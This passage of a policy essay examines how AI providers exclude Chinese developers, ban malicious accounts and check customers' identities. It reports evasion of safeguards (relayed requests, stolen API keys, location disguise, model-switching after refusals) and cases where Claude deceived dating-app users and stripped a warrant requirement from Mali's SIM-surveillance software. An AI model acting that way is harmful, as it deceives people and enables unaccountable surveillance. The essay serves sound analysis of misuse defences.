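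Moonshot and DeepSeek defeated the exclusion by relaying requests to Claude without their users' knowledge. According to Anthropic, one relayed request came from a user of Moonshot's Kimi model, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who uploaded surveillance footage of a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Others came through DeepSeek, from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force and from somebody working with data from a Russian defence agency. These are the customers Anthropic most wanted to exclude, and they received Claude's help anyway. They also sent sensitive data, including working passwords, to an American company, so the relaying may have harmed them as well.

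### The official advisory and the Chinese replies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency made similar accusations in a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Five of these are also on Anthropic's list of seven. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They accused DeepSeek of using Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, and Moonshot of using 18 American models, including Fable 5.

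The agencies also challenged the reported $5.6 million cost of training the model that made DeepSeek famous. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, they say the figure leaves out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them.

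A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. In private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitments. Distillation is a standard technique, but that defence doesn't address the use of thousands of accounts under false identities, which is the stronger part of the American complaint.

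CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing American AI companies for training models on their work without permission. This makes it harder for the companies to object on principle when others learn from material without the owner's consent, though it doesn't excuse the use of fraudulent accounts.

Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and reported in November 2026 that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Alibaba researchers described using two OpenAI models to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used an OpenAI model to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. The government documents encourage distillation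 as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they contain no instruction to distil American models.

This review is useful because it doesn't depend on Anthropic or on American intelligence. It shows that many Chinese researchers use American models and see no need to hide it. But openly published papers can't establish how much secret, large-scale activity took place, or how much it contributed to the leading Chinese models.

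### Resellers and the researchers who use them

People without Alibaba's resources can buy access from unauthorised resellers, many of which offer American models where the developers do not sell them, often at a discount. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied these services, which they call shadow APIs, by looking for them in the published code of research papers.

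They started with the 2,113 papers accepted in 2024 at two leading conferences, ICLR and ACL, that had code available. Of these projects, 92 used a large language model through an API, and 21, or nearly 23%, used at least one unauthorised reseller. They then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that sent requests to the same addresses, and repeated the search until they found no new resellers. In total they found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in regions such as China, where access to the official services is restricted.

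Zhang and colleagues tested three of the 17 services in depth, chosen for their popularity, accessibility and range of models. They compared answers from 24 endpoints, each supposed to supply a particular model, with answers from the official versions. Eleven endpoints failed a test meant to identify a model by its responses, and another three differed substantially from the original. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of questions correctly through official access, but only about 37% through the resellers.

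The test is probabilistic, so a failure doesn't prove that a reseller cheated. An unreliable connection can also make a good model perform badly. The 45.83% applies only to the three services tested, and the researchers do not extend it to the other 14. The sampling method is also biased, because it could find only researchers who published their code with the reseller's address still in it. It would have missed anyone who concealed the purchase, and it provides no evidence about businesses.

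The study is still good evidence that excluded researchers want these models badly enough to buy them from strangers. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 have since closed. But exclusion doesn't explain all the demand. Official prices are high for a student, and the three resellers also sold DeepSeek's models, which researchers in China could have bought directly. Some customers must have come for the price or the convenience of buying different models in one place.

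Huxiu's *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) reports that some Chinese resellers charge 5–30% of the official price because they draw on pools of cheap accounts. One service, b.ai, founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, gained more than two million users in less than six months. It lets customers log in and pay anonymously, so neither OpenAI nor anyone else can easily identify them.

Resellers also supply data to the distillers. According to Anthropic, SenseTime trained on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors. The vendors had obtained them from intermediaries that recorded their customers' exchanges. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller that sold only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect what its customers typed. A developer that buys its data this way doesn't need an Anthropic account, so Anthropic can't stop it by banning one. But the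 developer might be paying for answers from a cheap substitute for Claude, if the resellers that supply its data are like those that failed the test.

OpenAI has begun to regulate this market. *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that since 20 November 2026, services that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed its review and approval, while companies that build a model into their own apps have not. Approved services must match OpenAI's safeguards and investigate suspected abuse. Huxiu adds that a user banned by one service should not be able to sign up with another. It speculates that OpenAI would rather supervise resellers than abolish them because they reach customers it can't serve itself and can alert it to distillation. The rule gives honest resellers a reason to check their customers, but it will do little about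 resellers that never had permission and do not intend to ask for it.

### What Italians did without ChatGPT

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish data on what ordinary users do after losing access. One of the few measurements comes from Italy. At the end of March 2023, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, arguing that the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it and did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, then restored it on 28 April after adding privacy notices and an age check.

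The block came without warning and applied only to Italy, so researchers could estimate its effects by comparing Italy with other countries. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. They found that Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered. They also found a significant rise in the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions, judging by Google searches and traffic on Tor, a network that hides users' locations.

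If those figures are right, each Italian programmer lost about one day's work to the block, which had little effect after that. But the same economists got more complicated results the following year from data on more than 36,000 users. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) reports that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The estimate of a 50% fall therefore shouldn't be given much weight. The evidence that people looked for ways around the block is stronger, but the recovery in output doesn't prove that they succeeded, because some may have gone back to writing code by hand.

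The comparison with China has limits. The Italian block lasted four weeks, and everyone hoped it would end. OpenAI imposed it to satisfy a regulator and had little reason to pursue Italians who got around it, whereas Anthropic bans accounts and demands identity documents. Italians could also use Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, while people in China can turn to capable domestic models. Programmers are also better than most people at evading a block. Still, the Italian case suggests that a block based on location alone stops determined users for days at most, which is consistent with what happened to OpenAI's block in 2024.

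### Whether exclusion slows Chinese developers

Fraudulent accounts cost money, and a developer that has to keep replacing them will collect less data than one with an ordinary contract. Exclusion must therefore slow Chinese developers somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* states that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. It also reports that the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a difference that could explain the gap on its own. The gap also opened before OpenAI blocked China.

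How much an exclusion could slow Chinese developers depends on how much distillation contributes to their progress. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have closed part of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Just Security, which argues for sanctions and would have a stronger case if the estimate were large, concedes that the contribution of any given campaign is hard to measure from the outside. If the official is right, an effective exclusion could set Chinese developers back by months. Whoever is right, the current exclusion has achieved only a fraction of that, because it has not reliably kept them out.

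Just Security argues that companies can't fix this alone, because a developer that gets caught loses only some accounts. That seems to describe the incentives so far correctly, but it is less certain that government penalties would change them. After the White House published a memo on the problem, commentators at Lawfare doubted that the memo's plan would frighten China's AI developers.

The exclusion probably prevents little harm by the Chinese military. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute cited by Just Security, has documented dozens of military procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. The military already has a substitute (s is close to 1), so the exclusion helps only to the extent that Claude would have served it better. Glover's Solzhenitsyn principle might still justify Anthropic's decision as a refusal to take part. But if distilling Claude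 has improved DeepSeek's models, the military probably has some of Claude's abilities anyway.

### Who gains and who pays

As soon as they heard about OpenAI's block, the Chinese suppliers Alibaba and Zhipu urged developers to switch to their products, and Baidu offered to move OpenAI's former customers to its platform at no additional charge. An industry insider told the Securities Times, a state-backed newspaper, that many Chinese start-ups had been selling little more than a repackaged version of OpenAI's model and needed a replacement quickly. Radio Free Asia quotes a commentator who expected the block to slow smaller companies but to leave a gap in the market for giants such as Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent to fill.

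Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports as fact that the absence of American products spurred the growth of Chinese models. This is plausible, but the Chinese government had kept ChatGPT out before OpenAI blocked anybody, and it was already encouraging domestic developers. OpenAI's block also cut off developers who had been using its API, but nobody has published figures on how many of them moved or how much they spent. Two years after the block, Moonshot and DeepSeek were quietly passing customers' requests to Claude, presumably because its answers were better than their own, which suggests that domestic suppliers had not simply caught up.

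Successful exclusion might even help China in the long run. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. A Chinese developer that could no longer copy would have to invent more. That might take years, though, and supporters of exclusion want that delay.

The burden on ordinary users is easier to see. Large companies with lawyers and a reputation to protect will usually obey Anthropic's ownership rule, as will careful individuals, but a developer prepared to open thousands of accounts under false names will not. The exclusion therefore works best against the customers who would have done the least harm with Claude, and counting them would overstate the harm prevented.

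Those who keep trying get a worse and sometimes dangerous service. A researcher who buys from a reseller may be given a different model and publish results about one they never used. The reseller may also record everything the researcher types and sell it. People outside the excluded regions can be harmed too. Anthropic found names, email addresses and company data in some of the conversations that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot fed into Claude. Many of these conversations had come through services popular in the United States and Europe.

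Tighter enforcement is likely to add to these harms. The American agencies recommend that AI companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers wrongly flagged as distillers would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Distillers might notice the difference by comparing several models, which a student who relies on one can't do. Anthropic has also begun asking some users for identity documents, with inconsistent results for holders of Chinese passports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that by 12 November the company had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed. Outsiders therefore can't weigh the number of harmless people it turned away against the campaigns it disrupted.

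## Banning the accounts of hackers, scammers and propagandists

Scammers and propagandists are harder to detect than developers trying to copy Claude, who need millions of answers and so generate traffic that is fairly easy to notice. A scammer or propagandist may need only a few accounts, and most of their requests look like ordinary office work. Providers have to find them among millions of customers, and often do so only after the damage has begun. Much of the public evidence on account bans comes from reports that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on operations they have banned, but each company chose which cases to include and describes them from its own perspective.

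### How providers find and ban them

A ban usually begins with a lead. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes two internal sources, automated detection and user reports. Other organizations also provide leads. A research group called All Eyes on Wagner alerted Anthropic to a Russian-speaking user in the Central African Republic who was producing propaganda for a local radio station. OpenAI warned Anthropic about repeat offenders on OpenAI's platform, which led Anthropic to a user in Kenya who was requesting political tweets in batches of 50.

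Investigators then have to decide what the user is doing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places much of the suspicious activity in a "gray zone". Translating a letter, fixing some code or building a website could be innocent or one step in a fraud. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns across many requests.

If they conclude that the user is malicious, they look for other accounts run by the same people and ban all the accounts together. Anthropic also tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts, and adjusts its detection systems to recognise the same habits if the operators return. Both companies share indicators, such as web addresses and account names, so that other companies can search for the same people on their own services. Anthropic also passes some cases to the authorities.

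An AI provider may see propaganda while somebody is still planning and writing it, an advantage over a social network, which normally sees it only once it is circulating. But the provider cannot see what happens to the material after the user copies it elsewhere, so it depends on journalists, researchers and other companies to find out what harm it did.

### Bans, appeals and reinstatements

Anthropic (2025) reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 and 690,000 in the first half of 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025. These totals depend on how hard the company looks for violations and which rules it enforces, as well as on how much misuse there is, so the increase during 2025 doesn't show that misuse doubled.

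| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |

In the last of these periods Anthropic reversed about one ban for every 850 it imposed. The share of bans that were mistakes could be higher, because customers filed only 36 appeals for every thousand bans and Anthropic itself decided them. A legitimate customer who loses an account may open another or switch to a different chatbot instead of appealing. If even 1% of the bans were false positives, Anthropic would have wrongly banned 14,500 accounts in six months and restored fewer than an eighth of them. These figures don't show whether the true rate is higher or lower than 1%.

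The totals are also a poor measure of organised crime, because they include breaches of Anthropic's terms of service and regional rules, and they count accounts rather than people. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts while mass-producing fake news for livestreams. OpenAI counts networks instead in its threat reports. Between February 2024 and October 2025, it disrupted and described more than 40 of them.

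### What three operations had done before the ban

ShinyHunters is a loose group of criminals who steal companies' data and threaten to publish it unless the victims pay. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates using Claude to break into networks, not always through their own accounts. They stole API keys from their victims' systems. These codes let a company's software use Claude at that company's expense, and an attacker used one of the stolen keys for about three weeks. During that time the attackers broke into a French retail chain, probed an online identity service, continued an attack on a non-profit and worked on a shop for stolen payment cards.

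Throughout those weeks, the traffic appeared to come from a legitimate customer. The attacker had no Anthropic account to ban, so stopping him meant disabling a key that an innocent company's software might depend on. A French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties also used other people's keys for a month, mixing his requests with those of the keys' owners.

Criminals of this kind can do serious damage in much less than three weeks. In one break-in, the ShinyHunters affiliates used a single stolen token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they took more than a terabyte of data, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. Anthropic eventually banned the affiliates' accounts and worked with victims to limit the damage, but the ban could not recover the data already stolen.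 Anthropic does not say how long the whole operation had run.

Anthropic's second case is a Chinese app studio that ran more than 20 dating apps aimed at Americans. The apps advertised that every member was human, but Claude played about three in four of the people users saw. Hired workers handled the video calls, which a chatbot could not make. Users bought coins in the app to pay for extra messages, and Anthropic gives no figure for the money lost. Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas talking with at least 25,000 people over two weeks in April 2026. It looked only at those two weeks, so the apps may have been running for much longer before the ban. Claude stayed in character when some users told the personas about serious illness or acute distress.

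Model refusal was nearly useless against this scheme because the studio's instructions resembled those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payments. Anthropic could recognise the fraud only by examining the customer's activity as a whole. This is a strong reason for providers to ban accounts as well as train their models to refuse.

In the third case, from June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor. The user was building a system to analyse the social media posts of people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The system estimated their locations, sorted them into groups such as clerical, military and youth, and labelled members of the diaspora as supporters or opponents of the government. The user had also prepared more than 255 fake accounts.

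Anthropic caught this project at the pilot stage, though it does not say how long the pilot had run. It found no evidence that S2T had used the later steps in a leaked company brochure against real targets. Those steps include infiltrating private chat groups and breaking into phones. The ban therefore seems to have come before most of the harm. But S2T was marketing a surveillance product by 2023, so it could presumably finish the work with another model or its own programmers.

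A similar ban in Mali came too late. A consultant in Bamako used Claude to design and write software for the state intelligence service, which wanted to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes a dossier on any phone number. By the time Anthropic banned the account, the system ran on local machines with a local AI model, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but the surveillance could continue. Google had the same problem with the algorithms it had already delivered to Project Maven.

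### What banned users did next

OpenAI's reports describe several users who came back after being banned. One was "Stop News", a covert Russian propaganda operation, apparently run by a marketing company, with websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. OpenAI exposed it in October 2024 and a year later reported that it had banned a new set of the operation's accounts. OpenAI found that the operators were making far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and were using other companies' tools to produce videos, sometimes asking ChatGPT to write the instructions for those tools.

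The new version of Stop News attracted little attention. By August 2025 its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. One video reached 63,300 views, but OpenAI saw no sign that the videos had spread any further. The first ban did not keep the operators away permanently, though it may have kept them away for some months. The publicity may also have had an effect. VIGINUM, a French agency that tracks foreign interference, found that the operation's use of AI-generated images fell drastically after OpenAI and Meta published their reports.

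In 2024 OpenAI banned an influence operation that it called "A2Z". The following year Anthropic exposed an influence operation that used Claude, and OpenAI recognised the same actor behind it. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published the details. The case is good evidence that a banned operator can continue with another provider. It isn't conclusive evidence that the ban pushed the actor to Claude, because the actor might already have been using both companies' models.

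Operators who already use several models lose less when one provider bans them. Chinese-speaking hackers whom OpenAI banned had been asking ChatGPT how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other models for pictures and short replies that its hired workers could send.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) gives the most detailed evidence on whether users find substitutes. In mid-October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister of Japan. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The user's other reports mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models.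 The user took only about two weeks to get around the first refusal, which came from the model and was separate from OpenAI's ban on the account.

The campaign reached almost nobody. Its hashtag videos on YouTube had at most four views each, and the user reported that platforms removed nearly 200 of its social media accounts within days. Better writing would probably not have helped much, so ChatGPT's refusal doesn't seem to explain the failure. In a Russian operation that OpenAI also banned, a user generated seven posts with one prompt, and six different X accounts published one each. A post from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. The size of the audience seems to have depended on which account posted the text, not on which model wrote it. If so, AI adds little to such campaigns, and a social network may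 prevent more harm by removing a popular account than an AI provider can.

Some operators nevertheless prefer a model they are not allowed to use. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably in China, that disguised their location to get around OpenAI's regional block. They used ChatGPT to write posts and draw cartoons attacking American data centres and tariffs, although capable Chinese models were available. OpenAI does not know why they chose ChatGPT. They may have thought it wrote more convincing English, in which case an effective ban would have made their work worse. Few people engaged with the posts.

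OpenAI has a stake in this case. It needs data centres, so it benefits if the public associates opposition to them with Chinese propaganda. One of the groups also appeared to belong to a wider network that was spreading false claims about the company. To its credit, OpenAI acknowledged that the operators were exploiting concerns Americans already had and did not appear to have changed public opinion.

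### How much help another model would give

How much harm a banned fraudster can do with another AI model depends partly on how willing that model is to help. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested models' willingness at the UK's AI Security Institute in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*. They wrote sequences of twelve requests that followed romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive from planning to expansion. Some versions stated the criminal purpose openly, and others made the same requests sound legitimate.

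The researchers put these requests to 14 models and collected more than 20,000 answers. Another AI model graded the answers on two scales from 1 to 6. "Actionability" measured how close an answer came to something a criminal could use straight away. "Information access" measured how far it went beyond what experts would expect from a web search. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much each factor affected the grades. The table shows these estimates, which are not points on the six-point scales. A larger number means a wider gap between a factor's most and least helpful options.

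| Factor | Effect on actionability | Effect on information access |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of model | 4.82 | 2.98 |
| Whether the purpose was open or disguised | 2.86 | 3.00 |
| Type of fraud | 1.92 | 1.01 |
| Skill and organisation of the criminal | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Simple instructions meant to switch off safeguards | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The choice of model mattered most for actionability. For information access, it mattered about as much as whether the request sounded legitimate. On the actionability scale, 1 means a refusal and 3 means a customised draft that still needs work. When the purpose was disguised, the predicted score was 1.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.26 for a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 retrained to remove its safeguards. That Llama model is small and generally much less capable than Claude, so it probably scored higher because it was more willing to comply, not more skilful.

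This weakens the usual defence of bans. A fraudster banned from Claude might move to a model that gives more help with openly criminal work. In the formula, q could then be above 1, in which case the ban would increase harm.

But none of the models helped very much. Across all of them, 88.5% of answers scored 1 or 2 for actionability. Even the two models without safeguards produced ready-to-use material or better in only 22.5% of their answers. The average fraudster in this test would therefore have gained little by switching models.

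The study also leaves out much of what real scammers do with AI. According to OpenAI, they mostly use it for translation, messages and social media content, and Mai and colleagues did not measure how many victims a scammer could handle at once with that help. A careful model will usually translate a friendly message, because nothing in it looks criminal, and a more capable model will translate it better. A banned scammer who moves to a weaker model may therefore get worse help with this kind of work. The study also covered only text and simple attempts to get around safeguards, and all the models it tested date from 2025 or earlier. Its results therefore show the differences between models better than they show how much help a criminal could get at the end of 2026.

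### Whether a ban does more than move the offender

Many of the people in these reports carry on elsewhere after a ban. OpenAI found that scam centres very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with slightly different behaviour. When WhatsApp removed the fake investment groups run by one operation in Cambodia, the scammers told their targets that a jealous competitor had filed false reports. But a ban can be useful even if the offender eventually finds another model.

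A ban can delay an offender, though probably not by much. Opening a new account takes little time, and the companies rarely say how long a banned operator took to return. A short delay matters most when the offender is doing something urgent. A propagandist who loses a week just before an election may lose the chance to influence it, whereas a romance scammer can apologise to the victim for the silence and continue the scam.

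A ban can also destroy work, but operators often store their work outside the account. Anthropic found influence operations that kept their political doctrine, approved sources and lists of banned words in files, and reused them across hundreds of sessions. They could probably load the same files into another company's model. A ban is more disruptive when it interrupts an unfinished project that depends on a particular model's abilities, as it may have done with S2T.

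Intelligence is a more valuable gain, although it partly depends on not banning people too soon. The user whom ChatGPT had refused could still log in two weeks later, which is the only reason OpenAI learned that the Takaichi campaign had gone ahead. That user treated ChatGPT almost as an office secretary, and OpenAI learned about more than 100 tactics for harassing critics, including fake obituaries for a living dissident and false complaints meant to get people's accounts suspended. It also learned of a claim that 300 operators in a single province were doing this work. An immediate ban would have protected nobody from the Takaichi campaign, and OpenAI would have known less about the rest of the operation.

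This argument doesn't justify leaving every offender's account open to gather information, because a scammer's victims lose money while the provider watches. Watching is easier to defend when the model refuses the harmful requests anyway, or when the provider quickly passes what it learns to people who can act on it.

Warnings may do more good than the ban. A company that learns hackers have its passwords can change them, which protects it whichever AI model the hackers use next. OpenAI described a scam, probably run from Cambodia, in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money that earlier scammers had stolen. The FBI and at least one of the impersonated law firms had also issued public alerts. Anyone who has read such an alert is harder to deceive. In the formula, a warning lowers q even when the offender is certain to find a substitute, because his next targets are better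 prepared.

Broader bans meant to catch more scammers can also block people who use AI to detect scams. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This is the company's own estimate, and "up to" means the ratio could be much lower. But if it is roughly right, a provider that blocked a whole country because scam centres operate there could leave many potential victims without that help.

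### The offenders nobody caught

All these cases share a selection problem, because a provider can describe only the offenders it caught. Anthropic acknowledges that it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they are not typical. The reports leave out operators who never aroused suspicion and people who saw the safeguards and went elsewhere, so we can't use them to estimate what share of malicious customers the providers find.

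We also can't tell from the developers' reports what share of banned customers give up. OpenAI knows that Stop News returned because its operators used ChatGPT again and behaved in a recognisable way. If they had gone elsewhere, they would have dropped out of its records. Counting only the known returns would make bans look more effective than they are. Reports of striking comebacks could have the opposite effect, because a company has little reason to write about a scammer who was banned once and never seen again.

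The offenders in the reports may also do more or less harm than other offenders. Clumsy operators are easier to catch, but so are very large ones, because they leave more traces. In one case Anthropic traced about 70 fake news websites to a French advertising agency and said it had stopped the operation early, before it built a real audience. By then the sites had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency had set them up in mid-2025, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December onwards, so the sites had probably been running for months. A more careful operation that published a tenth as much but reached a real audience could have done more harm and might never have appeared in a report.

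Providers could reduce this uncertainty by choosing a random sample of banned operators and using shared indicators to look for them elsewhere. They could then publish how many reappeared, how soon and on which services. The study would miss anyone who had moved to a private model, but it would give a minimum estimate of how many banned operators move to other services, and that estimate would not depend on which cases a company found interesting.

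## Identity checks on customers

Banning a scammer's account does little good if the scammer can quickly open another. Most people have only one or two passports but can create any number of email addresses, so a provider that asks for a passport should find it easier to keep banned users out. OpenAI began asking organisations for identity documents in April 2025, and Anthropic began asking some Claude users for them a year later. Banks have run similar checks for decades, and their record suggests that AI companies should expect modest results.

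### What Anthropic asks for, and from whom

Anthropic has described the reasons for a check in two different ways. According to its help page *Identity verification on Claude* (April 2026), Anthropic may ask users for identification when they try to use certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. In June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* (2026), a spokesperson described the checks more narrowly, as applying to a "small subset of users" whose accounts Anthropic had flagged for possible violations but not banned. SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) likewise presents the check as a form of appeal. If so, the check may save some people from a ban. But a routine check could also reach people who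 have done nothing suspicious.

EconoTimes names two more specific triggers: using Claude from an unsupported region and reselling access without permission. The Miami Herald points out that Anthropic has not explained exactly what causes it to flag an account. A full explanation would help people avoid the check, but without one an honest user can't tell what they did to prompt it.

The user must photograph an original, physical government ID, such as a passport, driving licence or national identity card. Anthropic does not accept photocopies, student cards or digital licences. It may also ask for a live selfie. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* lists what the company may collect, including the document's number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video of the face, and a facial geometry template, which is a set of measurements that software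 can compare with the picture on the document.

Persona Identities, a company in San Francisco, carries out the check and keeps the images. Anthropic decides how long Persona may keep them. It can view the records on Persona's platform, for instance to review an appeal, but says it does not copy them. Anthropic also says it will not train models on the data or share the data for marketing, but will hand it over if the law requires.

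A customer who fails an identity check because of a blurry photo or an expired document can try again several times, then write to Anthropic through a form. If Anthropic bans a customer after the check, they can appeal to its Safeguards team, which deals with misuse. In the second half of 2025, before the checks began, Anthropic overturned about 3% of the bans that users appealed.

### How the rules changed between April and November

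| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic starts to check individuals |
| By late June | Banned users must log in to the banned account to appeal |
| 8 July | The privacy policy for Free, Pro and Max accounts adds identity and age data |
| By August | Anthropic also checks organisations, asking for their legal name, address and registration number |
| 12 November | Updated usage and regional rules take effect |

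The July change, summarised in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, covers only consumer accounts. Businesses that buy Claude under commercial terms have separate agreements, some of which already let Anthropic ask customers questions. Its terms for schools, for example, require the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests "to verify Customer's identity and use of the Services".

Anthropic also made smaller edits to the help page. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*, an anonymous comparison of two versions, shows that only the instructions for appeals changed in the first ten weeks. By November, Anthropic had dropped the requirement to log in before appealing. The November version of *Identity verification on Claude* is also vaguer than the original in two places. In April, Anthropic listed four reasons why it might ban somebody after a check,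 including opening an account from an unsupported location and being under 18. The November version gives only repeated policy violations as an example. In April, Anthropic also stated that Persona was contractually required to delete the data within set limits. The November version refers to "fraud prevention partners" instead of Persona and omits the sentence about deletion. Anthropic may not have changed what it does with the data, but it now promises less on that page.

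### OpenAI's checks on organisations

At first, OpenAI required identity checks only for access to advanced models. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reports that a customer could gain this access by submitting a government document from a supported country and becoming a "Verified Organization". Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to block developers from hostile countries, enforce its usage limits, protect its models from theft, and connect a real name to any dangerous request that got through the model's safeguards.

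The scheme has since grown, and a customer may now have to verify the business, a person or both, according to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*. For a business, OpenAI may ask for registration documents, a tax number, a description of what the organisation does or wants the models for, and proof that the applicant has authority to act for it. It may compare these with official records and run "compliance or risk screening". One person can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder to open many accounts in the same name.

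Failing OpenAI's organisation check usually has milder consequences for a customer than failing Anthropic's check. An organisation that OpenAI does not approve keeps the access it already had, whereas a Claude user can lose their account. OpenAI's mistakes therefore do less harm to legitimate customers, but a malicious customer who is refused its newest model can immediately use its older ones instead.

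OpenAI gives applicants little chance to dispute a mistake. It says its staff cannot manually override a result or give further details about a decision, and that only some checks can be appealed. In *[Help] "Organization could not be verified"*, a thread on its developer forum, one user complained that the system had rejected a valid document twice and then blocked further attempts. Another reported that OpenAI had reset the process, so staff have at least sometimes been able to help. OpenAI also asks some individual users for identification to confirm that they are eligible for its services, and its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company makes no exceptions.

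Other developers have made less specific promises. Nvidia's screening of heavy users and the vetted groups that Google DeepMind has described would leave most ordinary accounts unchecked. That is defensible, since somebody who wants a poem or a recipe poses little risk, but the developer still has to work out which accounts to check.

### The layers of a full check

Checking a passport and a selfie covers only the first layer of what banks call "know your customer" (KYC) checks. The table lists six layers and the risks each one does not address.

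| Layer | What the provider learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether a real person matches a real document | A real person with bad intentions, or one acting for somebody else |
| Ownership | Who owns or controls a company | Owners who hide behind other companies or people |
| Sanctions screening | Whether a government has blacklisted the customer | Anyone whom no government has listed yet |
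| Stated purpose | What the customer says it will do | Lies and later changes of plan |
| Monitoring | What the account actually does | Harm that looks like ordinary work, or that the customer spreads over several providers |
| Review and exit | Whether the customer still qualifies, and how to cut it off if not | Anything the customer has already obtained |

Identity checks work best against people who open many accounts. The man in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news would have needed other people's documents for most of them. The checks also give investigators a name to start from after a crime. But they do not stop someone who is willing to use their own name, perhaps because they expect nobody to notice or because they work for their own government.

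An identity check can also fail against an organised group that recruits people with clean records. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) describes unconfirmed reports that sellers have paid other people to pass Claude's check for their customers.

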